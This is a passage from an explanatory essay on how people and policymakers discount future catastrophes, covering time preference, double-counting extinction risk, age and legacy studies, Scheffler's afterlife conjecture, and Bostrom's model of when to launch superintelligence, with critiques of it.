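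Both arguments justify discounting for uncertainty, but they don't support pure time preference, which treats a death as mattering less just because it happens later.

Economists have long disagreed about whether discounting the future is a mistake. Arthur Pigou thought people do it because "our telescopic faculty is defective", so later pleasures look smaller than they are. If so, people should regret their choices when the future arrives, or change them when they are helped to picture it. But someone might picture a famine in 2150 clearly and still care less about it than about one today.

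The philosopher Derek Parfit defended caring less about later events by arguing that a person's hopes, plans and attachments change over the years, which leaves less reason to be concerned about one's distant future self. Frederick and colleagues knew of only one study that had tested whether people discount this way, and it found no relationship between how heavily people discounted money and how much they expected to change over the next five years. Even if Parfit was right, his argument covers only a person's own future. It gives no reason to care less about a stranger in 2100 than about a stranger in another city today, because people are no less connected to the first than to the second.

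Even a modest rate of pure time preference has consequences that its supporters may not accept. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) considers a rate of 3% a year in a society where generations are 25 years apart. Because younger people's lives extend further into the future, a government that applied this rate to whole lifetimes would value the welfare of someone over 50 about twice as highly as their children's and four times as highly as their grandchildren's, although all three may be alive at the same time.

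A woman who favors a 3% discount rate might reject it when she realizes that it gives more weight to her mother's life than to her daughter's. If she accepts that after thinking it over, her preference is not a distortion.

Cropper and colleagues also cite, with some sympathy, a practical argument for discounting lives at the same rate as money. If savings earn 4% a year, a budget that could save 100 lives today could save about 200 in 18 years, as long as the cost of saving a life stays the same. A government that gave present and future lives equal weight would save more lives by waiting, and in 18 years it would have the same reason to wait again. But this argument is about when to spend money and does not show that later lives matter less. It also depends on the opportunity to save lives still being there later, and money invested until 2060 cannot prevent a catastrophe in 2040.

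### Counting the risk of extinction twice

Uncertainty about whether society will survive is a good reason to discount future benefits, but it can cause errors in evaluating a program meant to make survival more likely. According to Graham and colleagues, official discount rates reflect the return on other investments, the expectation that later societies will be richer, and a premium for the risk that society collapses. That premium makes sense for a bridge, which is useless if nobody is left to cross it, but it can count the risk of collapse twice when applied to a program that would prevent the collapse.

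Suppose humanity faces a 0.5% hazard of extinction each year, and a program would permanently lower it to 0.4%. With a constant annual hazard h, humanity survives for 1/h years on average. The program raises this average from 200 years to 250, a gain of 50 years. This figure already fully accounts for the chance that humanity dies out first.

Now suppose an analyst discounts that benefit by a further 0.5% a year "for extinction risk". The 250 years shrink to 1/(0.004 + 0.005), or about 111, and the 200 years to 1/(0.005 + 0.005), or 100, so the benefit appears to be 11 years instead of 50. The analyst has lost more than three-quarters of the benefit by counting the danger twice, first as the harm to be averted and then as a reason to give less weight to the people the program would save.

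Dangers that the program does not affect still belong in the calculation. If an asteroid or a nuclear war could end humanity anyway, preventing an engineered pandemic adds fewer expected years. The analyst should count each of those hazards once in the scenario with the program and once in the scenario without it.

Pure time preference would reduce the benefit much further. At 2% a year, the program's value falls from 50 years to 1/(0.004 + 0.02) − 1/(0.005 + 0.02), or about 1.7 years. The 2% reflects a view about how much later lives matter, so including it is not double counting. But if an analyst reports only a combined discount rate, readers can't see that choice and may mistake the rate for an estimate of the danger.

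## How age, life expectancy and children bear on concern for the future

People's concern about future disasters might drop abruptly at the point when they expect to die, but the most direct test of this idea, a British experiment, found little sign of it. Such a drop would differ from discounting, which reduces the weight of a harm smoothly as the delay grows. Two people with the same discount rate will weigh a disaster in 2060 equally, even if one is 20 and the other 80. If expected lifespan matters, a man who expects to die around 2050 might care a good deal about a disaster in 2045 and hardly at all about one in 2055. If many people thought this way, an ageing electorate would have less and less reason to pay for prevention.

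### What the lifetime-horizon hypothesis predicts

The lifetime-horizon hypothesis is that people care less about a risk dated after they expect to die than about one dated before, and that the difference is larger than the extra delay alone would explain. Delay explains some of the difference because anyone who discounts the future will care somewhat less about a risk in 2055 than about one in 2045.

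Nobody knows exactly when they will die, so the drop need not be a cliff. Suppose a person keeps a fraction m of their concern for events they will not live to see. The weight they give a harm D years away is then:

w(D) = d(D) × [m + (1 − m) × S(D)]

Here d(D) is the ordinary discount weight and S(D) is the person's chance of still being alive in D years. If m is 1, the person's death makes no difference to the weight, and if m is 0, the person cares only about what happens while they are alive. If m is 0.4, an 80-year-old with a 17% chance of living to 95 gives a harm 15 years away about half the weight that discounting alone would give it (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50). A 30-year-old with the same m would give it nearly the full weight, because they will almost certainly still be alive in 15 years.

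The hypothesis therefore predicts that concern falls fastest over the years in which a person is most likely to die, which come sooner for older people. To test this, researchers have to ask people of different ages about dates before and after their own expected death. Comparing the average patience of the old and the young isn't enough, because they may differ for other reasons, and even if they don't differ, each group could still have a drop at its own expected death.

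### A direct test

*Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) reports a study of 2,405 British adults in three age groups. Each person chose eight times between two imaginary government policies for saving British lives. The policies varied in cost, policy area, number of lives saved (from 500 to 100,000) and when the benefits would arrive. About half of the participants saw the delay in years. The others read that the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after it or long after it.

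People preferred earlier benefits, as discounting predicts. Those who read about their own lifetime were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy if its benefits came shortly after their lifetime rather than within it. They were another 6 points less likely to choose it if the benefits came long after, so death did not stand out much as a boundary. But "long after" could mean 30 years to one reader and 300 to another, so the version with dates is a better test.

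The table shows how many percentage points support fell over the interval in which each age group could expect to die and over a much later interval. The intervals differ in length, so the figures in brackets give the fall per decade.

| Age group | Interval containing expected death | Fall in that interval | Fall between 65 and 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 50 to 65 years | 4 (2.7) | 12 (3.4) |
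| 35–54 | 30 to 50 years | 7 (3.5) | 10 (2.9) |
| 55 and over | 10 to 30 years | 10 (5.0) | 8 (2.3) |

Barnfield concluded that people do not especially prefer benefits they will live to see. Even in the oldest group, the decline in support looks more like a discount curve that gradually flattens than a drop at death. Their support fell about twice as fast around their expected death as it did later, but between 30 and 50 years, when most of them would already be dead, it fell almost as fast as around their expected death (4.5 points per decade).

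Participants might have expected to live longer or shorter lives than Barnfield assumed, so he contacted them again, and 1,995 said how long they expected to live. According to the study's *Supplementary Material*, using these answers gave much the same result. The answer options were broad, though. Someone who expected to live another 12 years would have picked "up to 30 more years", and Barnfield would then have counted a benefit 30 years away as falling within their life. Errors like this could hide a small drop. The study had enough participants to detect fairly small effects of delay, but detecting a difference between two such effects takes more people. The study is therefore much better evidence against a large drop than against a small one.

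The number of lives saved mattered more than the timing. Participants much preferred saving 100,000 lives long after their own deaths to saving 500 within their lifetimes. However, the choices concerned strangers and required no sacrifice, and Barnfield suggests that people's own lifespans could matter more for policies that affect them directly. Fear for their own lives could lead voters to give more priority to preventing a severe pandemic in 2035 than one in 2090, which most of them would not live to see. That fear might have no effect in an experiment about saving strangers.

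Americans also say that concern should extend well beyond a lifetime. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, asked how many future generations, of 25 years each, people should consider when making collective decisions. About a fifth of respondents belonged to a group whose concern for people hardly declines with distance into the future, and this group's average answer was 19 generations. The rest averaged nine, or about 225 years. A few very large answers probably raised these averages, and the question began by calling the protection of future generations a universal value, which encourages high answers. Still, someone whose concern ended at their own death would have answered two or three at most.

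In two further studies, Law and colleagues asked about the next 100 generations in blocks of five. One study measured how obliged people felt to help each block, and the other had them divide 100 points of moral concern among present and future people. Concern came close to zero only after about 50 generations, or 1,250 years.

### Survival beliefs, patience and saving

People who expect to die soon have a reason to care less about their own distant future. Whether they do is easier to study than whether they care less about other people's futures. Chao, Szrek and colleagues (2009), in *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability*, surveyed 175 people in townships around Durban, South Africa, where HIV/AIDS had made age a poor guide to how long someone would live. Participants estimated their chances of surviving for one, five and ten years, and chose between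 hypothetical sums of money, such as 54 rand today or 80 rand in 30 days.

The people least and most hopeful of surviving the year were the most impatient. The median discount rate was 4.3% a day among those who gave themselves at most a 60% chance of surviving, 0.8% among those who put their chances between 70% and 90%, and 4.3% among those who were certain they would survive. Age made no detectable difference.

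Expecting an early death can explain only part of the first of these figures. A 60% chance of surviving a year means a daily risk of death of about 0.14%, roughly a thirtieth of the discount rate. People who thought they might die within a year may also have needed cash more urgently. The longest delay was less than six months, so the study provides little evidence about patience over decades.

Research on age and patience is inconsistent too. Chao and colleagues describe an American study of 36 people in which older adults were the most patient, and a British study of 123 people in which the group with an average age of 75 was the least patient. A 2022 meta-analysis found no age difference overall. Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2024), in *Age-Related Differences in Delay Discounting*, argue that it did not account for income. Their own results depended on income, with no difference between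 the middle-aged and the old in households earning more than $80,000 a year. If shorter remaining lifetimes had a strong effect on patience, studies should find it more consistently.

People misjudge how long they will live, which complicates any link between life expectancy and concern for the future. *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019) found that young people underestimate their chances of survival and old people overestimate theirs. In examples from an earlier version of the paper, a 28-year-old man has a 99.4% chance of living another five years but puts it at 92.8%, which makes his risk of dying seem twelve times as high as it is. A 68-year-old has a 71.4% chance of reaching 78 but puts it at 82.4%.

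Heimer and colleagues then put these beliefs into a standard economic model of lifetime saving. The young saved 26% less, and retirees spent their savings 27% more slowly, than when the model used accurate survival rates. These percentages are simulated, but the researchers also found that people's survival beliefs correlated with how much they actually saved.

If people's concern about catastrophes depends on how long they have left to live, it presumably depends on how long they think they have. Older people are optimistic about this, so their concern would fade later than life tables imply. But saving for retirement mostly benefits the saver. A woman who learns that she has five years to live may sensibly stop adding to her pension and give more to her grandchildren, so a fall in her saving is not evidence that she cares less about the world after her death.

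### Ageing or generation?

Barnfield cites evidence that older people are less supportive of climate policy, which fits the idea that they don't expect to live to see the benefits. If that were the reason, delaying a policy's benefits should reduce support more among older people than among younger people. Two earlier experiments that he reviews found no such difference.

The gap might come from generation rather than age. A single survey cannot separate the two, because everyone aged 70 was born at about the same time. Someone who was 70 in 2018 left school in the 1960s, before climate change was a familiar public issue, and may have been less concerned about it all along. Today's 30-year-olds will lose interest as they grow old if ageing causes the gap, but not if generation does. The same uncertainty applies to age gaps in polls about AI.

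Following the same people for decades would help to detect an effect of ageing, although events such as wars and recessions would also change their views. The Norwegian study in which worry about climate change fell mainly among people born before 1980 lasted only a year, which is far too short to detect such an effect.

A quicker test would compare people of the same age who expect to live different lengths of time. Suppose two 70-year-olds have similar incomes and politics, but one has heart failure and the other has parents who lived to 100. The lifetime-horizon hypothesis predicts that the healthier one will care more about a disaster in 2045. Generation cannot explain such a gap, because they were born in the same year. Illness could still affect their answers in other ways, such as by leaving less energy for politics.

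### Whether parents look further ahead

Having children could lead people to care about a more distant future. A 40-year-old with a five-year-old daughter may expect to be dead by 2075 but hope that she will still be alive. If parents care about their children's lifetimes as much as their own, delaying a benefit until shortly after their own death should reduce their concern for it less than it would reduce other people's.

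In a follow-up survey, Barnfield asked participants whether they had children. The figures in the *Supplementary Material* show how often people chose a policy, depending on when it would save lives.

| | Within own lifetime | Shortly after | Long after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 59% | 50% | 43% |
| Non-parents | 57% | 49% | 41% |

Parents' support fell by nine points at the first step and non-parents' by eight, so there is no sign that having children reduces the drop. Barnfield had not planned this comparison, and it cannot show the effect of becoming a parent, because parents tend to be older and people who want children may think differently about the future before they have any. To measure that effect, researchers would need to question the same people before and after their first child, along with others who remained childless over the same years.

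The policies also saved anonymous British lives. A father might choose very differently if one policy protected his daughter's school from flooding in 2060. But he would be acting out of concern for her, which might not extend to other people alive in 2060 or to anyone born after she dies.

### Wanting to leave something behind

The wish to leave a good legacy can give people a reason to care about what happens after they die. Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, who studies decisions that affect later generations, has argued that such a legacy offers "a means of symbolic immortality". If so, thinking about death could make people care more about the future.

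*It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012) tested how reminders of death affect what people give to others in the future. In one experiment, the reminders led people to direct more of their lottery donations to needy people in the future, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*. In another, participants played a vice-president of an energy company who had to divide a new energy supply between the company's present needs and one of three recipients: another organization that would benefit now, another that would benefit later, or the participant's own company in the future (Medical Xpress, 2012). People would normally be expected to give less to others in the future than to others in the present, but the reminders reversed this tendency.

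If people cared only about events within their own lifetimes, thinking about death should make later events seem irrelevant. The experiments found the opposite, but they reminded people only that they would die, not when, so they do not show how concern changes at a particular date.

Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, studied 312 Americans. Half spent about six and a half minutes writing about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, and the other half wrote nothing. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity.

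The essay writers offered an average of $3.34 and the others $2.31 (d = 0.34). The writers also intended to do more about climate change (d = 0.36) and expressed somewhat stronger beliefs about it (d = 0.23). In a pilot study of 245 other people, the quarter who cared most about their legacy offered about twice as much as the quarter who cared least.

The essay experiment needs replication, and none seems to have been published. The instructions asked people to think about how they would benefit future generations, for instance by teaching skills. Since the comparison group wrote nothing, the larger donations might have come from thinking about helping people in general rather than about being remembered. The researchers tested whether the wish for a legacy explained the larger donations, but the result was inconclusive. The experiment also does not replicate Wade-Benzoni's, because it did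 not remind participants of death.

A wish to be remembered may not do much to prevent catastrophes. In ISSEP's *Stylianos Syropoulos on legacy motivations*, the psychologist distinguishes this wish from other reasons for leaving a legacy. A donor who wants to be remembered can put her name on a hospital wing, but nobody will know which lives she saved by paying for better monitoring of viruses. This gives her a reason to prefer the hospital that a donor who only wants to have helped doesn't have.

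Zaval and colleagues also report follow-up experiments suggesting that thoughts of legacy change behavior only when people feel some control over the outcome. That could be a serious obstacle to motivating people to act on the risk of human extinction. Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues rated governments' ability to meaningfully reduce that risk at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and typical citizens' ability at 3.0.

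### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

People's views about human extinction should reveal something about how much they value a future they won't live to see, because extinction would leave nobody to inherit anything. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might have a very long future, but he expected most people to disagree.

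*The Psychology of Existential Risk* tested his prediction but replaced the war that kills 99% of people with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80%. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. Some had first read a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. Others had read that the survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many participants judged the second difference to be greater.

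| Participants | No prompt | Reminder of the long term | Very long and happy future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American adults | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not tested | 77% |
| People committed to reducing existential risk | 86% | Not tested | 95% |

The unprompted answers have several possible explanations. A person who cared only about staying alive would find the first step worse, because it raises their chance of dying from zero to 80%, while the second adds only 20 percentage points. So would a person who counted deaths. Self-interest cannot fully explain these answers, since most people gave the same answer when the catastrophe killed zebras. Schubert, Caviola and Faber think people focus on the immediate victims.

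They also described a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them. Everyone alive could live out their life, and most of the loss would come later. Among British participants, 47% thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse, about twice as many as when the catastrophe killed people. Among Americans, the figure was 29%, not significantly higher than the 19% in the original version. Even this version does not isolate concern for the world after one's death, because younger participants would live to see a society without children.

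The effect of the reminder is more informative. The reminder consisted of facts that participants presumably already knew, yet it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Someone who had decided that nothing after their death mattered would have had no reason to change their answer. Some participants may have just followed the instruction to consider long-term consequences, but others had probably not thought about those consequences before. The analysis also excluded people who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, and more of those people had read the reminder. When they are included, the British share still rises from 19% to 39%.

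In follow-up research published in 2026, Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad. Among the reasons it would be bad, participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. The first two concern far more than the respondents' own lifetimes. The median respondent also thought that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction and should spend 11%.

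Coleman and colleagues did not test whether reminding people of the long-term future would raise extinction from sixth place in their ranking of tasks for society. Schubert, Caviola and Faber's reminder changed how bad people thought extinction would be compared with a smaller catastrophe. But a change in perceived severity may not be enough to raise extinction's priority, which hardly changed in the experiment that contrasted extinction with the loss of a city.

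## Whether it is a mistake to weigh a risk by one's own remaining life

A man of 80 who ignores the danger of a pandemic in 2060 because he will be dead by then may have all his facts right. If he is making a mistake, it is probably in what he cares about. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people care far more about the world after their death than they realize, so the man may have misread his own values. Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, has calculated how much risk from AI people should accept if only the lives of those already alive count. On many of his assumptions, they should accept a high risk of extinction for the chance of a much longer life, and the old should accept more risk than the young.

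### The asteroid and the last generation

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asked his audience to suppose that they would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death. He expects that few people would be indifferent to the asteroid just because they would already be dead. He also expects that many would come to see what they were doing as pointless. A cancer researcher might give up, because a cure could take decades to find and would help patients only until the asteroid arrived. She had been willing to work on a cure she did not expect to live to see, so she would be giving up because everyone else would die, not because she would.

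Much of the horror would be for friends and children who would die early. To remove this source of horror, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile, so nobody has to die early but no more people will be born. Scheffler finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread, and that people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, perhaps even reading novels or eating well. He calls the core of this prediction, that people would lose such confidence, the afterlife conjecture.

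Scheffler compares that world with the real one, where almost everyone now alive will be dead in a hundred years and no government treats this as an emergency. Universal infertility need not shorten anyone's life and would only prevent strangers from being born, yet people would regard it as a catastrophe. His main conclusion is that, in some respects, people care more about whether strangers are born after them than about their own survival.

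One objection is that people may accept their own deaths only because they have always expected to die. Scheffler replies that a generation that grew up knowing it was the last would probably lack confidence in its activities from the start. Another objection is that people might dread infertility because nobody would look after them in old age. He replies that they would still be horrified if robots could provide the care. Both replies are plausible, but they rest on his sense of how people would react.

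If he is right, someone can be mistaken when they say that nothing after their death matters to them. A man of 75 might spend his weekends planting oaks so that people will have a wood to walk in a century from now. Human extinction in 2060 would leave no one to walk there. Even if he says that extinction then is no concern of his, he has a reason by his own standards to reconsider, as does the widower with a trust for his granddaughter.

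### Whether people would lose heart, and whether they should

The afterlife conjecture is hard to test, and Scheffler claims to describe only his own attitudes and those of people who share them. The experiments in which thoughts of death or legacy led people to give more to the future are consistent with it. The results of Schubert, Caviola and Faber's sterilization scenario fit it less well, since fewer than half of their participants thought that going from 80% of people sterilized to everyone was worse than going from nobody to 80%. But the researchers asked participants to compare outcomes, not whether they would still want to go to work.

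Even if people did lose heart, they might be wrong to. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman imagines a sculptor carving ice for a one-night exhibition who learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will admire the sculpture for the same few hours, so it is hard to see why her work should matter less. Scheffler thinks such work may draw some of its value from belonging to a tradition that will continue. But he accepts that people could be wrong to lose confidence in some of their activities, and he expects friendship and relief from pain to still matter.

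Timmerman adds that most people's projects mainly concern people who are already alive, and that they could replace many of their other projects. He compares them to a family who spend years preparing to visit the Louvre, arrive to find that it has burned down, and have a better holiday than if they had visited it. On this view, infertility need not make anyone's life worse overall, although people would still have good reason to regret it.

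Other philosophers doubt that Scheffler has found a limit to egoism. Timmerman reports that Harry Frankfurt and Niko Kolodny both suggest the concern Scheffler describes is rather self-centered. The researcher may want future patients to exist so that her own work will have meaning. *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race* (Metz 2016) defends Scheffler's conclusion by appealing to people's attachment to humanity rather than their contribution to its future. This defense can also apply to people without long-term projects. A retired woman who spends her days on crosswords is making no contribution that extinction would undermine, but she may still be attached to humanity, as she might be to a village she left long ago.

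The conjecture also applies only to the imminent end of humanity. Few people lose heart because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would leave plenty of people to finish the cancer research. Scheffler's argument therefore gives people a reason to care whether humanity survives the next few generations, but much less reason to care about smaller disasters after their death. *Valuing the “afterlife”* (2023), a critique of the argument, accepts that if the argument were sound, it would support at least a limited form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.

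### The case for impartiality over time

Another argument for caring about later disasters, which does not depend on how anyone would feel, is that people's happiness has the same value whenever they live. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that this is so from "the point of view of the universe". As Timmerman explains, taking this view means judging the world from outside, without imagining oneself as any particular person in it. Derek Parfit made a related point with the case of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where a child steps on it a hundred years later. The fact that the child had not yet been born does not excuse the person who left the glass.

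The argument's premises are that an injury's moral importance depends on what it does to the person who suffers it, and that neither the date of the injury nor somebody else's death changes that effect. It follows that the child's injury matters equally whether the person who left the glass had ten years to live or fifty.

People who reject this conclusion usually reject the demand for impartiality. Most people think a mother may rescue her own child before two strangers. She is favoring a particular person rather than a particular time, so the same principle would let a grandfather favor his granddaughter's life in 2060 over a stranger's life today. The principle also justifies failing to help strangers more easily than it justifies injuring them. For example, a grandfather may spend his savings on his own family, but that doesn't permit him to leave broken glass where other people's grandchildren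 will step on it.

People who give equal weight to harms whenever they occur can still disagree about how bad extinction would be. The child in the wood exists and is hurt, whereas extinction would prevent later people from existing. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, so on this view the absence of those later people harms nobody. On other views, every good life that extinction would prevent is a loss. Someone can therefore give a death in 2060 the same weight as a death today and still object to extinction only because of the people it would kill.

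### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what follows for AI if one counts only people who are alive now. Superintelligence, by which he roughly means AI far more capable than humans, might kill everyone, but it might also cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette, because people alive now will die anyway without superintelligence.

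His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

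(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The exact lifespan hardly matters, since 1,000 years would still give a threshold of 96%. The general condition is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6%. If success added only 20 years and left quality unchanged, the threshold would be 33%.

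Waiting can make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. The wait that maximizes life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. The table shows how the answer changes as Bostrom adds further assumptions. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and the initial risk is always 50%.

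| Assumption added | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (years of life only) | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% annual discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Aversion to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

In the first row, the wait is longest at intermediate rates of progress, because slow progress makes waiting pointless and fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Discounting usually favors delay because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that success would bring. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count as about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years count as about 18. By the same reasoning as before, the threshold for an immediate launch drops from 97% to 44%. But if life after success would be much better,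 discounting can favor launching sooner.

Aversion to risk usually favors waiting too. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He models this by giving each extra year less value the more years a person already has.

In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study, so the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it.

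### Why the old and the young might disagree

Bostrom argues that, other things equal, old or ill people should prefer an earlier launch date than young, healthy people, because they have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and are more likely to die while waiting. He adds that someone with a beloved grandchild might prefer a later date than they would if they considered only their own prospects.

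He does not calculate thresholds for different ages, but they follow from his formula. The table compares someone with 55 years left (roughly an American of 25) with someone who has nine (roughly an American just over 80). For each person, it gives the highest risk at which an immediate launch would still increase their expected years of life. The last row uses discounted years.

| What success brings | 55 years left | 9 years left |
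|---|---|---|
| 20 extra years | 27% | 69% |
| 1,400 years in total | 96% | 99% |
| 1,400 years in total, discounted at 3% a year | 36% | 78% |

If success adds 1,400 years to both people's lives, the years they could lose hardly matter by comparison, and they disagree only about risks between 96% and 99%. If it adds 20 years, they disagree about every risk between 27% and 69%. Without discounting, the gap between their thresholds is widest at a gain of about 22 years. Discounting restores much of the disagreement even when the gain is 1,400 years.

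The two may also disagree about when to launch, with or without discounting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and success brings 1,400 years, the younger person should wait about 12 years and the older one should launch immediately. The formula uses a constant yearly risk of death for each person, but real death rates rise with age, so it overstates both people's chances of dying in the next few years. Both should therefore wait longer than these figures, though the younger person should still wait much longer than the older one.

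For a danger with no benefits, such as a pandemic, a short remaining life only reduces what a person stands to lose. With AI, it can also make them want to take the risk sooner.

### People the model leaves out

The paper dismayed the mathematician Olle Häggström, who points out in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's earlier work was largely about the enormous number of people who could live in the far future, and that the new model leaves them all out. As Bostrom notes, he showed in 2003 that on an impersonal view, which counts those people, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. The choice of whom to count can therefore affect the conclusion more than any of the numbers.

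Bostrom does not present the model as his complete view. The version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, opens with a warning that the best date also depends on important factors he has not covered. In reply to critics, he has said that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it could be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. Häggström expected such a defense and rejects it. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the impersonal one for later. He also dreads the paper reaching policymakers. They could easily miss its main condition, because it calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this depends on counting only existing people. This flaw in Bostrom's presentation does not affect the calculation.

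Some people think we should focus on those alive today. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that only short-term consequences are reasonably predictable, so governments should be very reluctant to impose large, concrete harms on living people for speculative benefits in the distant future. This argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts of what society will be like in 500 years. It is much less convincing for extinction, because we can predict that if humanity dies out, nobody will be alive in 500 years.

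A person-affecting view could count what existing people want for the future, including humanity's survival, as well as the length and quality of their lives. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but thinks it may roughly cancel out, because some grandparents want a later date for their grandchildren's sake and some grandchildren want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Häggström replies that he also cares about future generations, and nothing in the model offsets that concern. Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences but says they belong in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not done. If Scheffler is right, this is a serious omission even for someone who counts only living people, because extinction would take away much of what makes their lives seem worthwhile.

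Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in the model. He thinks most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they or their parents were dying. But if he is roughly right, anyone using the model to justify an early launch would have to claim to know people's interests better than those people do themselves.

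### Long lives, lotteries and consent

The 1,400-year lifespan is itself doubtful. If safe superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing it, and people otherwise lived their usual 40 years, a successful launch would give them an average of 176 years. The threshold would then fall from 97% to 77%, and adding a 3% discount rate would lower it to about 7%. The conclusion that people should accept a very high risk therefore depends heavily on giving full weight to centuries of life that they may never get.

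Superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer, either. If ordinary medicine greatly reduced death rates, fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this and finds that the best pause would then be longer, though usually not by much if people discount at 3%. He has also said that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far.

People disagree about how much the extra centuries would be worth. In *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler argues that living forever would undermine people's confidence in what they value, much as imminent extinction would. His argument may not apply to a life of 1,400 years, which is still finite. Bostrom says that old people seem to reject the view that someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give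 up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their answers show that they valued the next year, but are only weak evidence of how much people would value another thousand years.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model then gives the same result for a plan that is certain to kill 96% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. Bostrom has replied that the 97% threshold marks where life expectancy stops rising and does not mean the risk is acceptable. He also thinks actively killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead. His reply is reasonable, but in making it he concedes that a gain in life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

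Finally, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless at least a solid majority of the world's population agrees. Bostrom has said that patients normally make the final decision about surgery and that an analysis like his can inform whoever decides. But unlike a patient who agrees to heart surgery, a company that launches superintelligence would be risking everybody's life.

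### Which weightings are errors

Some ways of weighing a risk by one's remaining life are mistakes whatever one's values. The retired nurse made one when she let her own prognosis change her estimate of whether a pandemic would happen by 2050. Another is to count one's death twice. A woman might value a benefit in 2060 at a fifth of its normal worth because she has a one-in-five chance of living to enjoy it, and then discount it more steeply "because I may not be around". Bostrom avoids this by including the risk of death separately and using the discount rate only for pure time preference.

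It is also an error to treat one's own stake as everyone's. A health minister of 75 makes this error if he rejects a vaccine program because it would barely improve his own chances, since the program would save the same number of lives if he were 30. Someone who reads Bostrom's 97% as the risk that society should accept makes a similar mistake, as does an old voter who takes her own threshold as a measure of what is good for the young.

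The man who plants oaks is inconsistent rather than wrong about the facts. He could resolve the conflict by giving extinction more weight, or by deciding that he plants trees only because he enjoys it.

A consistent egoist makes none of these errors. If he has thought carefully about the asteroid and still feels nothing, Scheffler's argument does not apply to him, since it starts from attitudes he lacks. Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe" sets a moral standard for him, but Sidgwick was never able to prove that it is irrational for an egoist to ignore it. People who care about others can also disagree, without being mistaken, about whether it is a loss if future generations never exist and about how far they may favor their own families.

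These disagreements matter more when the weighting affects other people. With a 3% discount rate, a woman with nine years left could reasonably accept a 60% chance of immediate death for the chance of another 1,400 years, if the gamble affected only her. If she launched a technology that carried the same risk for everyone, she would also be risking the 55 years a 25-year-old expects to live, and at the same discount rate he would refuse the gamble.

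## How the public weighs AI risk

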